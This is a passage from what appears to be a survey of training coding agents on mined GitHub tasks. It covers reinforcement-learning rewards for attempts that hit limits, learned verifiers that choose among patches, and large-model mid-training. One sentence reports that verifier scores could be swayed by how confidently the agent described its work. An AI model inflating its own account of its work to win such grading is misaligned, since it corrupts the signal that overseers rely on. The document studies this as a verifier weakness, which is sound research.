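According to Song and colleagues, DeepSWE trained on R2E-Gym tasks without first imitating a teacher on them. It scored 7.8 points higher than the 34.4% that imitation had achieved with the same collection. The base models differ, so the gain can't be credited to the training method alone. But the result shows that a model can reach a useful level by learning from test results, without demonstrations of those tasks.

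The Nebius model comes from work by Golubev and colleagues on long, multi-turn interactions, and Zhao and colleagues list its score in their comparison. By 2026, a smaller model trained only by imitation had surpassed both results, scoring above 57%.

SWE-Master is the best documented case, partly because the first version of its training failed. About 20% of the model's early attempts hit a limit on time, tokens or turns before it submitted a patch. Many of these attempts were stuck in a loop of writing and rewriting tests. When Song and colleagues graded the unfinished attempts anyway, 24.3% were correct, so roughly one in twenty of all early attempts had solved the task but received no reward.

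They first tried DeepSWE's method of excluding attempts that reach the limit from training, but the reward declined steadily and training collapsed. They then graded the code as it stood at the limit and gave a correct patch half the normal reward, and training was stable. The half reward also provides a training signal on tasks that the model always solves. If three correct attempts finish on time and a fourth reaches the limit with a correct patch, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the model learns to submit sooner.

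After training, the model worked for longer, ran more commands and made more edits, with many runs lasting 120 to 140 turns. Its score rose from 57.8% to 61.4%, a gain of 18 tasks. Filtering the trajectories produced about the same gain, while the smaller model gained 29 tasks.

It isn't clear how much of this is new ability. With eight attempts per task and a model picking the best, the imitation-only version reached 70.2% and the reinforcement-learning version 70.8%. This reduced the reinforcement-learning version's lead from 3.6 points to 0.6. Reinforcement learning may have mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

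Chen and colleagues report the larger gain, about 10 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. Their 42.0% score is the peak of a noisy training curve, so it slightly overstates the result. They also report 75.3% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Alibaba's flagship model at the time, but give no score for the same model before this training. The 75.3% therefore shows that a leading laboratory used the method in production, but not how much the tasks contributed.

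### Choosing among several attempts

Training a learned verifier requires examples of both successful and failed attempts, so it can use the failures that imitation learning discards. Pan and colleagues trained theirs on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed trajectories. The verifier rates each attempt based on the problem statement, the trajectory and the patch, and the agent submits the highest-rated one.

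In the table, "best possible" is the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved, which a perfect verifier would reach.

| Agent | Attempts per task | One attempt | Chosen attempt | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym 32B | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% |
| R2E-Gym 32B | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| SWE-Master 32B, after reinforcement learning | 8 | 61.4% | 70.8% | 76.2% |

Each method captured between half and two thirds of the possible gain. The SWE-Gym verifier did best with examples from both the teachers and the student. With examples from the teachers alone, it levelled off at about 22%, presumably because the student fails in ways that a stronger model rarely does.

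Jain and colleagues compared a verifier of this kind with a second model that writes new tests and runs them on each patch. Either method alone stopped improving at 42% to 43%, and the combination reached 51%. The generated tests often didn't distinguish good patches from bad ones, while the verifier's scores could be influenced by how confidently the agent described its work. The two methods make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's.

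SWE-Master selects among patches using SWE-World, the model that predicts test results, and averages three predictions per patch. All of these gains require multiple attempts per task, which multiplies the compute used by the number of attempts. They should therefore be reported separately from single-attempt scores, though published comparisons sometimes mix the two.

### Use in large published models

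Developers of large models use mined tasks at several stages of training. Chen and colleagues describe a "mid-training" phase between pretraining and final tuning. Qwen3-Coder-480B produced the 500,000 trajectories mentioned earlier by working on SWE-Universe tasks through five agent programs. Training on these raised an 80-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 50.3% to just over 61%. Using several agent programs should keep the model from depending on any one program's commands, although the team doesn't test this separately.

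*GLM-5* reports training a 744-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in more than 10,000 real software engineering environments, along with terminal and search tasks. Mid-training also used about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests as plain text, joined with related source files from the same repositories. This text totals about 160 billion tokens.

For every environment, the developers used about a thousand pairs that nobody had to install or test. A model can learn from plain text what fixes look like and how projects fit together, but not what happens when its own patch is wrong, which may be why the developers still built the environments.

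The KwaiKAT team discloses more about quality for KAT-Coder-V2.5 than most teams do for their models, including the acceptance rules and container faults described earlier. Anyone comparing task collections on unreliable infrastructure could easily mistake such faults for a property of the tasks.

The published benchmark scores for all of these models reflect the combined effect of every training stage, so they can't show how a model would have done with half as many environments, or with none.

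### Other languages and other kinds of work

The strongest evidence on programming languages other than Python comes from the SWE-Universe mid-training, where scores rose by more than 15 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and about 11 on the Python benchmark. Three quarters of SWE-Universe's tasks are in languages other than Python, so the model trained mostly on the languages being tested. To measure transfer from Python to other languages, Chen and colleagues would have needed a second model trained only on the Python tasks. If that model had also gained 10 points in the other languages, teams could skip many difficult C++ builds.

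Some of what a model learns from Python tasks seems likely to transfer to other languages, because searching a codebase, reproducing a fault and rerunning the tests are much the same in Go as in Python. Build errors and type systems differ more, and a model trained only on Python tasks has had no practice recompiling code after a change.

There is very little evidence on whether training on these tasks improves agents at work other than resolving issues. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith, Scale-SWE, SWE-Master and SWE-Universe all report results on versions of SWE-bench. These benchmarks include some feature requests, but nobody has used them to measure whether an agent got better at designing a program, reviewing someone else's code or writing documentation.

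Training on GitHub issues could make an agent worse at some other tasks. An agent rewarded only for changing code until tests pass may be too quick to edit when a user only wants an explanation. GLM-5's developers trained it separately on terminal and search tasks, then added a stage for general conversation, which suggests that they didn't expect practice on GitHub issues to cover everything else.
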